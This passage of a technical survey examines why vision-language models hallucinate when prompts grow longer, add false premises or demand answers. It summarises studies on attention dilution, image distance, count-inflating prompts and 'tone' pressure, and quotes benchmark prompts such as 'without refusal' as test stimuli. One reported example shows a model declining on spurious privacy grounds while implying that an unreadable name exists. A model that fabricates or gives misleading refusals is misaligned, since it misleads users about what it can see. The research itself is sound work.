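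In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) turned claims from models' own long descriptions into yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-1.5 described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant, neither of which was in the picture, but correctly answered no when asked about each one separately. This is evidence against the explanation that models simply reach the limits of their vision in longer answers, describing the large, clear objects first and then misidentifying the small ones that remain.

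The researchers checked 100 such questions per model by hand, a small sample to divide among three kinds of claim. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 94% of the time when it denied that an object was present and 97% of the time when it confirmed one. The model could therefore often recognise that an object it had described was missing. Its short answers about attributes and relations were less reliable, with 74% to 82% correct.

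Short questions sometimes draw less reliable answers than requests for a description, contrary to what Han and colleagues conclude. In an early experiment, reported in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed mPLUG-Owl 100 photographs and asked whether each contained certain objects that were not in it. The model said yes more than 80% of the time. When asked for a description instead, it mentioned the objects it had wrongly confirmed in only about 10% of its answers.

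Wang and colleagues suspect that training on obliging answers had biased the model towards answering yes. They had also chosen ten objects that models were especially likely to hallucinate. In a description, a model can leave out an object it is unsure about, but a direct question forces it to say yes or no. Short answers are therefore safer only if the model can answer without a bias towards yes.

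Normal X-rays partly test the idea that models invent things when they run out of true things to say. A normal X-ray has no abnormal findings, so any that a model reports are invented. Gemini 3 Flash had errors in 89.1% of its answers about normal X-rays, compared with 66.5% to 68.7% of its answers about other X-rays. But GPT-5.1 and Qwen2-VL had lower error rates on normal X-rays (54.0% and 43.4%) than on X-rays with findings. The comparison is uneven because models can only omit findings from X-rays that have them. Wang and Li think models may invent findings because their training data contains too many abnormal reports. Asking for possible diagnoses may also encourage speculation.

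A more direct test would ask models for three, six and twelve details of each picture, using both simple and crowded pictures, and check every claim in order. If models invent details when they run out of real ones to report, the error rate should rise sooner for simple pictures than for crowded ones. If length alone makes models less reliable, the error rate should rise at about the same point for both.

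### Long reasoning before the answer

Some multimodal models write a long chain of reasoning before they give a final answer, which may be short. Chat services often hide this reasoning from the user, but the model still relies on it, so an error in it can affect the answer.

In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by the length of the reasoning, and compared accuracy at each rank. Harder questions tend to draw longer reasoning, but every rank contains the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

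The models had to classify an object or solve a mathematics problem with a diagram. The researchers added one to four distractors, which didn't change the correct answer. Some were extra objects in the image. Others were sentences that lengthened the mathematics problems and fitted the diagram but weren't needed for the solution.

Longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy. Distracting sentences in the question made the reasoning longer, and accuracy fell as it grew. Distracting objects in the image also lowered accuracy, but without making the reasoning much longer.

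Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the distraction comes as an image or as text. To check this, they also put distracting text into the images, which again lowered accuracy with little change in length. For the mathematics problems, however, they used handwritten expressions in the images and full sentences in the questions. To isolate the effect of the format, they would need to use the same sentences in both places.

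Reasoning that drifts towards irrelevant objects may lead to a wrong answer without being any longer. The researchers counted the visual attributes that the models mentioned in their reasoning. As they added objects to the image, the total number of attributes stayed about the same, but a larger share described the distractors. This share was strongly correlated with accuracy. Further experiments, which blocked part of the model's attention, suggested that the attributes in the reasoning directly affect the answer.

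These experiments measure whether the final answer is correct, so they don't show how many false statements the reasoning contains. A model may describe a distractor accurately and still choose the wrong answer because of it. Errors could also cause longer reasoning, since a model may write more once it has gone wrong. The researchers tried to control the length of the reasoning through the prompt, which would have helped to test this possibility, but the models didn't respond reliably.

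## How added text weakens the use of the image

A longer question can lead to a false answer even when the answer is a single word. If a user mentions the bread and the guests before asking about the knife, and the model wrongly replies "Yes", the reply makes only one claim, so the error can't be the result of making more claims. The extra text may instead have weakened the influence of the image and made the model rely on its language prior. This could happen even if nothing in the added text contradicts the image.

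### Sharing attention between image and text

When a model computes attention, it gives each token in the sequence a score, s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, w, that add up to 1, and the image attention share is the part that falls on the image:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\qquad\text{image attention share}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}w_i$$

The sum in the denominator covers both text and image tokens, so each added word takes some weight from the image if the other scores stay the same. A model computes many such sets of weights in every layer, and researchers usually report an average.

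In the simplest case, where every token has the same attention score, the image's share of attention is the number of image tokens divided by the total number of tokens, so adding text lowers it. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens for an image and InstructBLIP only 32, according to *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

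| Text tokens | Share with 576 image tokens | Share with 32 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | 62% |
| 200 | 74% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 2% |

Li and colleagues found that a few image tokens receive far more attention than the rest, and that some of these have nothing to do with the question. A model could therefore give much of its attention to the image and still neglect the part that matters. Their method, which reduces the influence of the irrelevant tokens, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 84.5% to 88.0% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 77.1% to 78.2% when they were chosen adversarially.

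### Long passages between the image and the question

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Images in Sight*, measured how the share changes in practice. They put passages from Paul Graham's essays between an image and a question about it. The passages ranged from 1,024 tokens to 32,768, which is roughly 25,000 words. The essays were unrelated to the images, so the correct answers stayed the same.

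The researchers measured attention at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. In a LLaVA model with 8 billion parameters, the share of attention on the image fell from 11.08% with no passage to 1.51% with the longest passage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 5.74% to 1.38%.

Unlike in the equal-score illustration, the image's share of attention was low even for the short prompts, in which image tokens usually far outnumber words. The share also fell less steeply than simple dilution would predict. In the LLaVA model, the ratio of image attention to text attention fell about eightfold, while the amount of text probably grew several hundredfold, so the average token in the essays must have received much less attention than the average token in the short prompt.

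Accuracy often fell too, but the drop varied by model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 85.8% of POPE questions correctly with no passage, 72.8% with about 8,000 tokens and 51.6% with the longest passage, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 84.8% with about 16,000 tokens, then fell to 77.8% with the longest passage. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 85.0% even with the longest passage. Xu and colleagues warn that their results don't establish a general law that access to the image declines with distance, and that the share of attention doesn't directly measure understanding. They also measured attention and accuracy on separate sets of questions.

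Some of the lost accuracy may not come from false statements about the image. With the longest passage, InternVL3-2B scored 1% on questions about charts and 0% on GQA, a test of general questions about photographs. The scoring software marks a response wrong if the model reaches its length limit or the software can't find the answer in the response, so scores this low may partly reflect problems with format. Other errors do concern the image, but not all of them involve describing something that isn't there. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered that a picture contained no license plate.

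Rewritten questions are usually far shorter than these passages. The padded kitchen question has about 30 words, and even the heavily altered prompts in Zhou and colleagues' fuzzing tests averaged roughly 350. The shortest passage that Xu and colleagues inserted has about 750. But at that length, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on chart questions fell from 76.6% to 26.6%, and the researchers could not identify a single cause. This sudden drop looks more like a change in how the model responds than a gradual decline in its use of the image.

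Models can also depend heavily on text when the prompt contains other images. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025), seven older models captioned images after receiving several captioned example images. Replacing the example images with black squares made little difference for most models, which suggests they relied mainly on the example captions. But the examples added images as well as text, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of a longer question.

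### Distance from the image

Added text competes for attention and moves the question further from the image. Xu and colleagues found that this distance can also cause errors.

InternVL3-2B scored 50.0% on POPE when the full passage appeared between the image and the question. It scored 70.6% when the same passage appeared before the image, so that the question came directly after the image, and 79.6% with no passage. Much of the loss therefore depended on where the text appeared.

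This is possible because attention scores depend on position. The models in the study use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors for each token by angles that depend on the token's place in the sequence. The score between a later token at position m and an earlier one at position n is

$$s_{m,n}=\frac{\bar q_m^{\top}R(n-m)\,\bar k_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here q̄ is the later token's query vector, k̄ is the earlier token's key vector, d is the number of entries in each vector, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The rotation can raise or lower the score, so greater distance doesn't always mean less attention.

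The researchers then increased the distance between the image and the question without adding text, by altering the position numbers in a short prompt. On TextVQA, a test about text in photographs, a shift of about 24,000 positions lowered the scores of all four models tested. LLaVA lost about six points.

The loss in accuracy also depended on whether the researchers created the gap by moving the question or the image. On POPE, moving the question 8,000 positions later lowered InternVL3-2B's accuracy by 11.2 points, but moving the image the same distance earlier lowered it by only 0.4. Moving the question also separates it from everything else before it, so some of the larger loss may have nothing to do with the image.

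### Moving the image closer

Xu and colleagues propose reversing this change in distance. The model reads the image and the passage as usual and stores a vector for each token. Before the model reads the question, the software rotates the stored image vectors so that they encode the positions they would have if the image came directly before the question. The passage stays in place, and the model needs no further training.

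If the original distance was d₀ and the passage added Δ, the new distance is

$$d=d_0+(1-\rho)\Delta$$

Setting ρ to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to 1 removes all of the added distance. Across six models, average accuracy on POPE with the longest passage was 62.9% at ρ = 0 and 77.4% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1.5, which moves the image too far, accuracy fell to 54.5%.

With ρ set to 1, the correction improved 97 of 100 scores from ten models on ten tests, but it did not fully reverse the loss. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 79.6 on TextVQA with no passage, 37.6 with the longest passage and 71.6 after the correction. The correction added at most 0.33% to the running time of three of the four models the researchers timed, but about 30% to that of InternVL3-2B, whose position encoding changes with the length of the input.

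Applying this to lengthened questions would take some care, because the software must separate the passage from the question. That is easy when an essay comes first, but harder when the background and the question share a sentence, as in "Since my sister has just baked this bread, is there a knife on the table?"

### A few more words in a counting question

An experiment on counting used added text closer in length to that of a rewritten question. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) generated pictures with up to 50 simple objects and asked models to count them. They began with a general prompt and then added details about colour, pattern and shape. These details described objects already in the picture, so the correct count stayed the same.

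The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right number when the objects were patterned, for example with stripes or dots.

| Details in the prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 17.2% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Colour | 15.6% | 16.6% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Pattern | 15.2% | 9.4% | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Pattern and colour | 14.4% | 11.2% | 17.4% | 23.2% |
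| Pattern, colour and shape | 13.2% | 9.6% | 17.8% | 23.0% |

All four models were less accurate with the most detailed prompt than with the general one. Sengupta and colleagues write that accuracy fell steadily with each added detail, but this isn't true of Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-9B, which were least accurate when the prompt mentioned only the pattern. Although Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave fewer exact answers with the most detailed prompt, its average error fell from 54% of the true count to 32%.

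Extra detail in the prompt can help or harm, depending on the picture. It often helped when the background was patterned instead of the objects. Naming one detail raised Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy from 16.9% to 26.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 9.0% to 16.8%. InternVL3-9B's accuracy changed by no more than 2 points with any prompt.

Dilution of attention can't explain the losses, because the most detailed prompt is only about four words longer than the general one. If all tokens had equal attention scores and the image had 576 tokens, a few extra words would lower the image's share of attention by about one percentage point.

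The attention measurements also don't explain the losses. The researchers mapped where two of the models attended in the picture and compared this with where the objects were. When the objects were patterned, more detailed prompts increased the overlap, as measured by one of the two mapping methods, even though the models counted the objects less accurately.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest that processing several details at once interferes with counting. A simpler explanation is that the wording confuses the model. A prompt of the form "Count the number of dots pattern with blue color objects" is ungrammatical, and a model might count the dots on the objects instead of the objects. Asking for "blue objects with dots" would help separate the effect of detail from the effect of confusing language.

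### When the model still needs the image

If added text makes the image harder to use, it matters at what point the model needs the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* by blocking attention to the image at different points and measuring how much accuracy fell. Blocking prevents chosen tokens from attending to the image but keeps everything the model has already computed. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the tasks included counting coloured shapes in artificial scenes and objects in photographs.

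When the model gave only a final answer, blocking attention from the answer tokens to the image caused no observable loss, as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered accuracy. The model seems to collect the visual information it needs while it reads the question, so for a one-word answer about a knife, any harm from added text would probably happen before the model starts to write.

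The results were different when the model reasoned step by step before answering. In the artificial scenes, blocking access to the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy. Blocking it after 32 tokens lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much, and blocking it after 64 tokens had only a small effect. In the photographs, the loss had already faded by 32 tokens. The model lost no accuracy when it received the same instruction to reason but had to answer immediately, so the instruction itself did not cause the loss.

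Osaka and colleagues found that what the model had already written mattered more than how far it had got in its answer, so this pattern may not mean that the model needs the image only near the beginning. In one task, they first asked which quarter of the picture contained an object such as a yellow star, with the correct reply, "lower left", already in the conversation. They then asked how many objects in that quarter were green, which requires information about colour that the first reply doesn't give.

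For each answer, the researchers found the point where the model first named the colour of another object and the point where it had stated enough colours to give the count. The positions of these points varied between answers. Blocking access to the image before the first point lowered accuracy, but blocking it after the second caused no observable loss.

The researchers also replaced the stored image information with that of a recoloured picture with a different correct count. This shifted the model's answers towards the new count if done before the model had stated the colours, but caused no observable shift afterwards. By then, the model may have been relying on the colours in its own text, which would also carry forward any mistakes in them, or it may already have determined its answer.

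Supplying the colours in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt fully described the objects, including their colours, blocking access to the image no longer lowered accuracy. Accuracy still fell when the description left out the colours, or when the added text was unrelated and of the same length. A longer question can therefore make the image less necessary if it states the relevant detail, but adding a story about guests leaves the model as dependent on the image as before.

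A model's reliance on the image can differ even when the text so far is identical. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer, varying whether the model could access the image while processing the question. When it could, blocking access for the rest of the answer lowered accuracy from 87% to 81%. When it could not, the same block lowered accuracy from 80% to 66%. The earlier access had left the model with useful information that was not in the text.

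Blocking all access is more drastic than diluting attention with a few extra sentences, so we can't predict the effect of a longer question from these losses. The results about stated colours also come from one model and artificial scenes. A second model, InternVL3-14B, showed some of the same patterns, but the question's access had an effect only at the start of the answer.

### Whether low attention causes errors

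A drop in the share of attention given to the image could accompany errors without causing them. A long passage lowers that share, but it also increases the distance from the image and gives the model more text to interpret. To test whether the lower share causes the errors, researchers have to change attention directly.

The correction for distance, one such change, raised the LLaVA model's image attention share on TextVQA questions with the longest passage from 3.55% to 12.05%, and its score also rose. But a larger rise in attention on a question did not reliably come with a better answer. Across three models, the correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, so the change in attention accounts for at most 14% of the variation in improvement.

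This weak link may partly reflect the fact that Xu and colleagues measured attention at the last token of the prompt. When Osaka and colleagues blocked attention from that part of the prompt, it had no observable effect on direct answers, while blocking attention from the question did. A low share at the last token could therefore be harmless if the model had already extracted the relevant information at earlier tokens. Attention from the words of the question, such as "knife", might predict errors better.

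Where a model attends within the image also matters. In all six models tested, the correction increased the share of image attention that went to the text containing the answer, by an average of 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points. In the license plate example, the model attended more strongly to the plate after the correction and read the number correctly.

Simply increasing attention to the image can greatly reduce accuracy. Sengupta and colleagues doubled the attention weights on all image tokens in every layer, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. On pictures with patterned backgrounds, counting accuracy fell from 33% to 7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 32% to 16% for Kimi-VL-A3B. Halving the weights also lowered accuracy, to 10% and 20% respectively. On ordinary photographs, doubling the weights raised accuracy slightly, by 1.4 and 4 points.

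More selective changes had smaller effects. Strengthening attention to the objects and weakening attention to the background in late layers raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 33% to 35% on the artificial pictures and from 22% to 26% on photographs, but lowered Kimi-VL-A3B's by about 2 points on both. These results show that attention affects accuracy, but a higher share of attention does not always improve it.

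Methods that adjust attention have also had mixed success with long passages. Xu and colleagues compared their correction with four others on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 51.6% on POPE with the longest passage. Their method raised the score to 63.4% and another raised it to 62.0%, but the remaining three reached only 52.0% to 54.2%.

### Training on words that depend on the image

Changing attention while a model answers does not change what it learned in training. Some training examples can be answered without the image, and in the others many words can be predicted from the text alone. Training equally on all examples and words does little to teach a model to use the image. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, Lee and Hwang (2026) therefore propose training mainly on the words that the image helps to predict.

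They measure this help with visual information gain. For a word a_t in the correct answer, the gain is

$$\text{gain}_t=\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q,I)-\log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},Q)$$

Q is the question, I is the image and a_{<t} is the answer so far. The second probability uses a blurred image with the visual details removed. The gain for a whole answer is the average of its tokens' gains.

In one example, the question is what is on the floor near a red towel, and the answer describes a white cat beside its bowl. The gain was 0.923 for a matching picture, so the image made each token about 2.5 times as likely on average. It was 0.409 for a picture of a cat that wasn't white and −0.520 for a picture of a dog. The gain varies much more between single words. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, one occurrence of "white" had a gain of 3.59, so the image made it about 36 times as likely. The gain for "of" was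 0.01.

The training method ranks the examples by their average gain and keeps a chosen top percentage. The lowest average gain among the kept examples is the threshold for individual tokens. The model still reads each complete answer, but it learns only from the tokens that meet the threshold. Lee and Hwang report that models trained this way relied more on the image and performed better than models trained on all the data.

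This training addresses the language prior that might lead a model to say "Yes" to the question about the knife. The training is not specific to long questions, and a model that has learned to use the image could still fail to use it after a long passage. Testing the trained model on short, reworded and padded versions of the same questions would show whether it still relies more on the image when the text is longer.

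## Premises and demands that a rewrite adds

Longer questions often contain more premises and demands than short ones. If there is no knife on the table, a model can answer "Is there a knife on the table?" with no. If the user asks "What is the handle of the knife made of?", the model has to reject the false premise that there is a knife.

People can add such a premise without noticing. Someone who writes, "I have to slice this bread for six guests, so is the knife next to it sharp enough?" has added background but has also assumed that there is a knife next to the bread. Demands can cause similar problems. "Read me the brand name on the blade" asks for information that isn't in the image, and "Do not refuse" discourages the model from saying so.

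A model may make this kind of error even in a one-word answer if it goes along with the premise. The same model may correctly say that there is no knife when the user asks directly, so the error doesn't require poor vision.

### Recognising an absence and rejecting a premise

Khayatan and colleagues built HalluScope to separate these two abilities. The benchmark has two sets of 3,000 photographs, one with candidate objects from MSCOCO's labels and the other with candidates from an object detector. Each photograph comes with four questions, and the table shows the four for a photograph of a baseball game.

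| What the question is about | Question | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| An object in the picture | Does the image contain a baseball bat? | Yes |
| An unrelated object that is absent | Is a statue present in the image? | No |
| A plausible object that is absent | Does the image contain a baseball cap? | No |
| An attribute of that plausible object | What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter? | There is no baseball cap |

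To choose the plausible object, the software measures how strongly two objects a and b are associated across the photographs, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

P(a) is the share of photographs that contain a, and P(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. If 10% of the photographs contained a knife, 5% contained bread and 2% contained both, they would appear together four times as often as expected by chance. Their PMI would be log 4, or about 1.39. The software adds up each candidate's positive scores with all the objects in the picture, then picks the absent candidate with the highest total.

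The table gives the share of correct replies on the MSCOCO set.

| Model | Object present | Unrelated object absent | Plausible object absent | False premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

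All five models could usually tell whether an ordinary object was in the picture. They did worse when the object was absent but fitted the scene, and worse still when the question assumed it was there.

The last two columns also give a minimum for how often a model answered the direct question correctly but failed to reject the premise. InternVL3.5-8B denied the plausible object for 64.9% of the photographs but rejected the premise for only 41.6%, so this happened for at least 23.3% of them. The minimum is 16.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

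The two questions differ in format as well as in premise. The direct questions end with an instruction to answer only yes or no, while the attribute questions leave the form of the answer open. An open question that assumes nothing, such as "What, if anything, is the batter wearing on his head?", would help separate the effect of the premise from the effect of the format.

The scoring may also make some models look better than they are. GPT-5-mini judges whether each open answer indicates that the object is present, and it is instructed to treat unclear answers as not indicating this. If a model asked about the colour of a missing chair replies only "Red", its answer may count as rejecting the premise because it never mentions a chair. Qwen2-VL-7B also helped verify which objects were absent, and this could partly explain why it did best on plausible absent objects.

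### Training a model to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B to give answers that fit the image. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, is a form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer y to an input x, they compare its probability under the model in training, π_θ, with its probability under the original model, π_ref:

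$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_{\text{preferred}})-r(y_{\text{rejected}}))\big)\right]$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The weight w makes some pairs count more than others. GPT-5-mini scored each pair from 1, for answers that mean nearly the same thing, to 3, for pairs where one answer mentions an object the other does not.

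The researchers generated the training images with Stable Diffusion 3 and checked which objects they contained. They then had each model write most of its own answer pairs, giving it a correct hint about the image to produce the preferred answer and a false hint to produce the rejected one. The prompts included questions with true or false premises, yes-or-no questions, and requests for descriptions.

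Because of the hints, Qwen2-VL's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185, so the model could learn to favour short descriptions instead of accurate ones. Training it only on these descriptions shortened its captions by more than 70%. The researchers therefore added pairs of similar length, some of which they made by replacing one sentence of a description with a false claim and having the model continue from there.

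The table shows results for the weighted version of the method. The HalluScope figures combine both sets of photographs, and CP-Bench is a separate test with 750 true premises and 750 false ones.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5, before | LLaVA-1.5, after | Qwen2-VL, before | Qwen2-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope: rejects a false premise | 5.9% | 84.7% | 58.0% | 82.8% |
| HalluScope: denies a plausible absent object | 58.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
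| HalluScope: confirms an object in the picture | 94.9% | 84.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| CP-Bench: rejects a false premise | 0.5% | 73.5% | 19.2% | 75.0% |
| CP-Bench: accepts a true premise | 100.0% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 69.6% |

Both models became much better at rejecting false premises but also rejected more true ones. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 accepted nearly every premise on CP-Bench, true or false. After training, it accepted fewer than three quarters of the true ones.

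The training made both models better at telling true premises from false ones, not just more likely to reject premises. The average of the two CP-Bench rates rose from 50.3% to 73.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 53.6% to 72.3% for Qwen2-VL. A model that accepts or rejects every premise would average 50%. Qwen2-VL kept its general abilities, while LLaVA-1.5 lost some, falling from 38.0 to 35.6 on MM-Vet.

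Training a model to reject false premises doesn't necessarily make it better at recognising that an object is absent. Khayatan and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 with their version of Antidote, an earlier training recipe. With the best settings, the model rejected 81.8% of HalluScope's false premises, but its accuracy on direct questions about plausible but absent objects fell from 58.5% to 53.9%. It may have learned to reject a certain kind of question more than to check the image.

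### Prompts that overstate a count

A premise can also be wrong about a detail of something that is in the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested false counts. The researchers first asked three models how many objects an image contained, and kept only the images that each model counted correctly. They then asked each model to describe one to five more objects than there were, for example four waterlilies in a picture of three.

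When the image contained two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They repeated the prompt's false number in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number in up to 80–90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered; one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models were also less certain of larger counts. When asked for the number directly, they gave the correct number a lower probability as the number of objects rose, and neighbouring numbers a higher one. The correlation between these probabilities and going along with the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Uncertainty about the image therefore seems to make some models more likely to accept a false premise, but it leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

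Prompt length can't explain these errors, because "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" is one word shorter than "How many waterlilies are there in the image?" The rewrite adds a false count, but it also changes the task from counting to describing, and a model that is describing flowers may not check how many there are. Asking it to describe "the waterlilies" would show how often it gives a wrong count when the prompt doesn't supply one.

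To find out how the false number gets into the answer, the researchers disabled attention heads, the parts of a model that each compute one set of attention weights. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average, which removes the information the head carries from the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this corrected the count, then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models.

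| Model | False count, all heads working | False count, random heads disabled | False count, selected heads disabled | True count, all heads working | True count, selected heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction of at least 40%. The drops are 41 to 54 percentage points, so the selected heads accounted for 84–97% of the repeated false counts. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect.

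The models could still count with these heads disabled. Accuracy on the direct question rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about a point or less in the other models. Results on POPE were the same or slightly better. On MM-Vet, Janus-Pro fell from 46.5% to 44.8% and Qwen2-VL from 43.9% to 42.8%. Disabling these heads also made the models much less likely to repeat a false colour, so the heads don't deal only with numbers.

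Many of the heads are in the first layer of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different vision encoders but versions of the same language model, and they share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. This suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model. Disabling the heads also shifted attention towards the image. These prompts are short, so this effect differs from a long passage diluting attention.

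### Demands for an answer that the image can't give

Some rewrites add pressure to answer. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tone Matters* with Ghost-100, a set of 600 synthetic images that each lack the requested information, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock with no hands. Any specific name or time in an answer is therefore a fabrication. They asked about each image in five ways. These are the prompts for a badge, with the two longest abridged.

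| Level | Prompt | Words in the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No. | 12 |
| 2 | Please attempt to transcribe the name printed on the badge. | 10 |
| 3 | Accurately transcribe the name printed on the badge shown in the image. | 12 |
| 4 | You are required to provide the transcription of the name… | 18 |
| 5 | You will immediately provide the name… without refusal, explanation, or deviation. | 17 |

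As judged by people, the share of answers containing fabrications rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). Tone does not fully explain this jump, because the level 1 prompt asks whether the name is visible, while the level 2 prompt asks for the name and assumes the badge has one. The level 2 prompt is also two words shorter.

Above level 2, stronger wording sometimes lowered the rate of fabrication. The rate fell between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL, between levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful wording can trigger refusals that models learned in safety training. The paper's introduction overstates the pattern by saying that stronger demands consistently lower the rate.

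A refusal of this kind doesn't always mean the model has rechecked the image. In one example, a model gave the name on an unreadable badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at level 3 and "NATURAL" at level 4. At level 5, it declined to disclose the name, saying that this might compromise privacy and security. It didn't make up a name, but its answer still implied that there was one to disclose.

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 800 images and nine open models, using rules to detect fabrications automatically, and found the same uneven pattern. Between the mildest and strongest prompts, the fabrication rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6%. Gemma-4-E4B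 rose from 1.5% at level 1 to 13.5% at level 3, then fell to 0.1% at level 5.

Some models' answers also became more definite at higher levels. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer on a scale from 1 (a refusal or denial) to 5 (a false claim with several invented details). DeepSeek-VL's average rose from 2.80 at level 1 to 3.33 at level 4, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 2.39 at level 1 to 2.85 at level 5.

The paper's average fabrication rates are inconsistent. DeepSeek-VL's is 61.8% in the text but 52.2% in the table. Gemma-4-E4B's is 2.05% in the table, but the three rates above would make it at least 3% even if the other two were zero. The direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

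The 200 new images in the extension show scenes that suggest an object that is meant to be missing, such as a speaker at a podium without a microphone. The stronger prompts are much longer than the mild ones, and they change the rule for answering. At level 4, the prompt tells the model to favour "PRESENT" when uncertain. At level 5, the model must answer "PRESENT" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that answers "PRESENT" may be following the rule, but the scoring counts this as a hallucination.

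Some of these images may also contain the object. Among the images in which a person's actions suggest the missing object, 22% failed an automated check of the design requirements. Overall, 717 of the 800 images passed, but Jiang and colleagues based the main results on all 800.

These studies don't separate the effects of tone and content, but they show that added instructions can raise or lower fabrication depending on the model. The same might be true of the stacked constraints and appeals to authority in Zhou and colleagues' fuzzing tests.

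### Misleading background before a simple question

False information can also come before a question that assumes nothing. In *PhD*, a set of about 102,000 yes-or-no questions, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked some questions alone and then repeated them with two kinds of context. "Inaccurate" context mixes accurate captions with a general statement that may not apply to the picture. For a photograph of giraffes, one such context mentions that zebras often graze beside them. "Incorrect" context contradicts the image. With both kinds, the prompt tells the model to follow the image if the text disagrees with it.

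The score combines R_yes, the share of questions with the answer yes that the model gets right, and R_no, the same share for questions with the answer no:

$$\text{PhD Index}=\frac{2\,R_{\text{yes}}\,R_{\text{no}}}{R_{\text{yes}}+R_{\text{no}}}$$

A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, because it misses every question whose correct answer is "no". The table shows results for two of the better open models of 2023 and early 2024.

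| Question about | Model | No context | Inaccurate context | Incorrect context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Qwen-VL | 0.784 | 0.631 | 0.253 |
| Objects | LLaVA-1.6-13B | 0.789 | 0.491 | 0.176 |
| Attributes | Qwen-VL | 0.794 | 0.416 | 0.184 |
| Attributes | LLaVA-1.6-13B | 0.658 | 0.407 | 0.145 |
| Counting | Qwen-VL | 0.611 | 0.332 | 0.174 |
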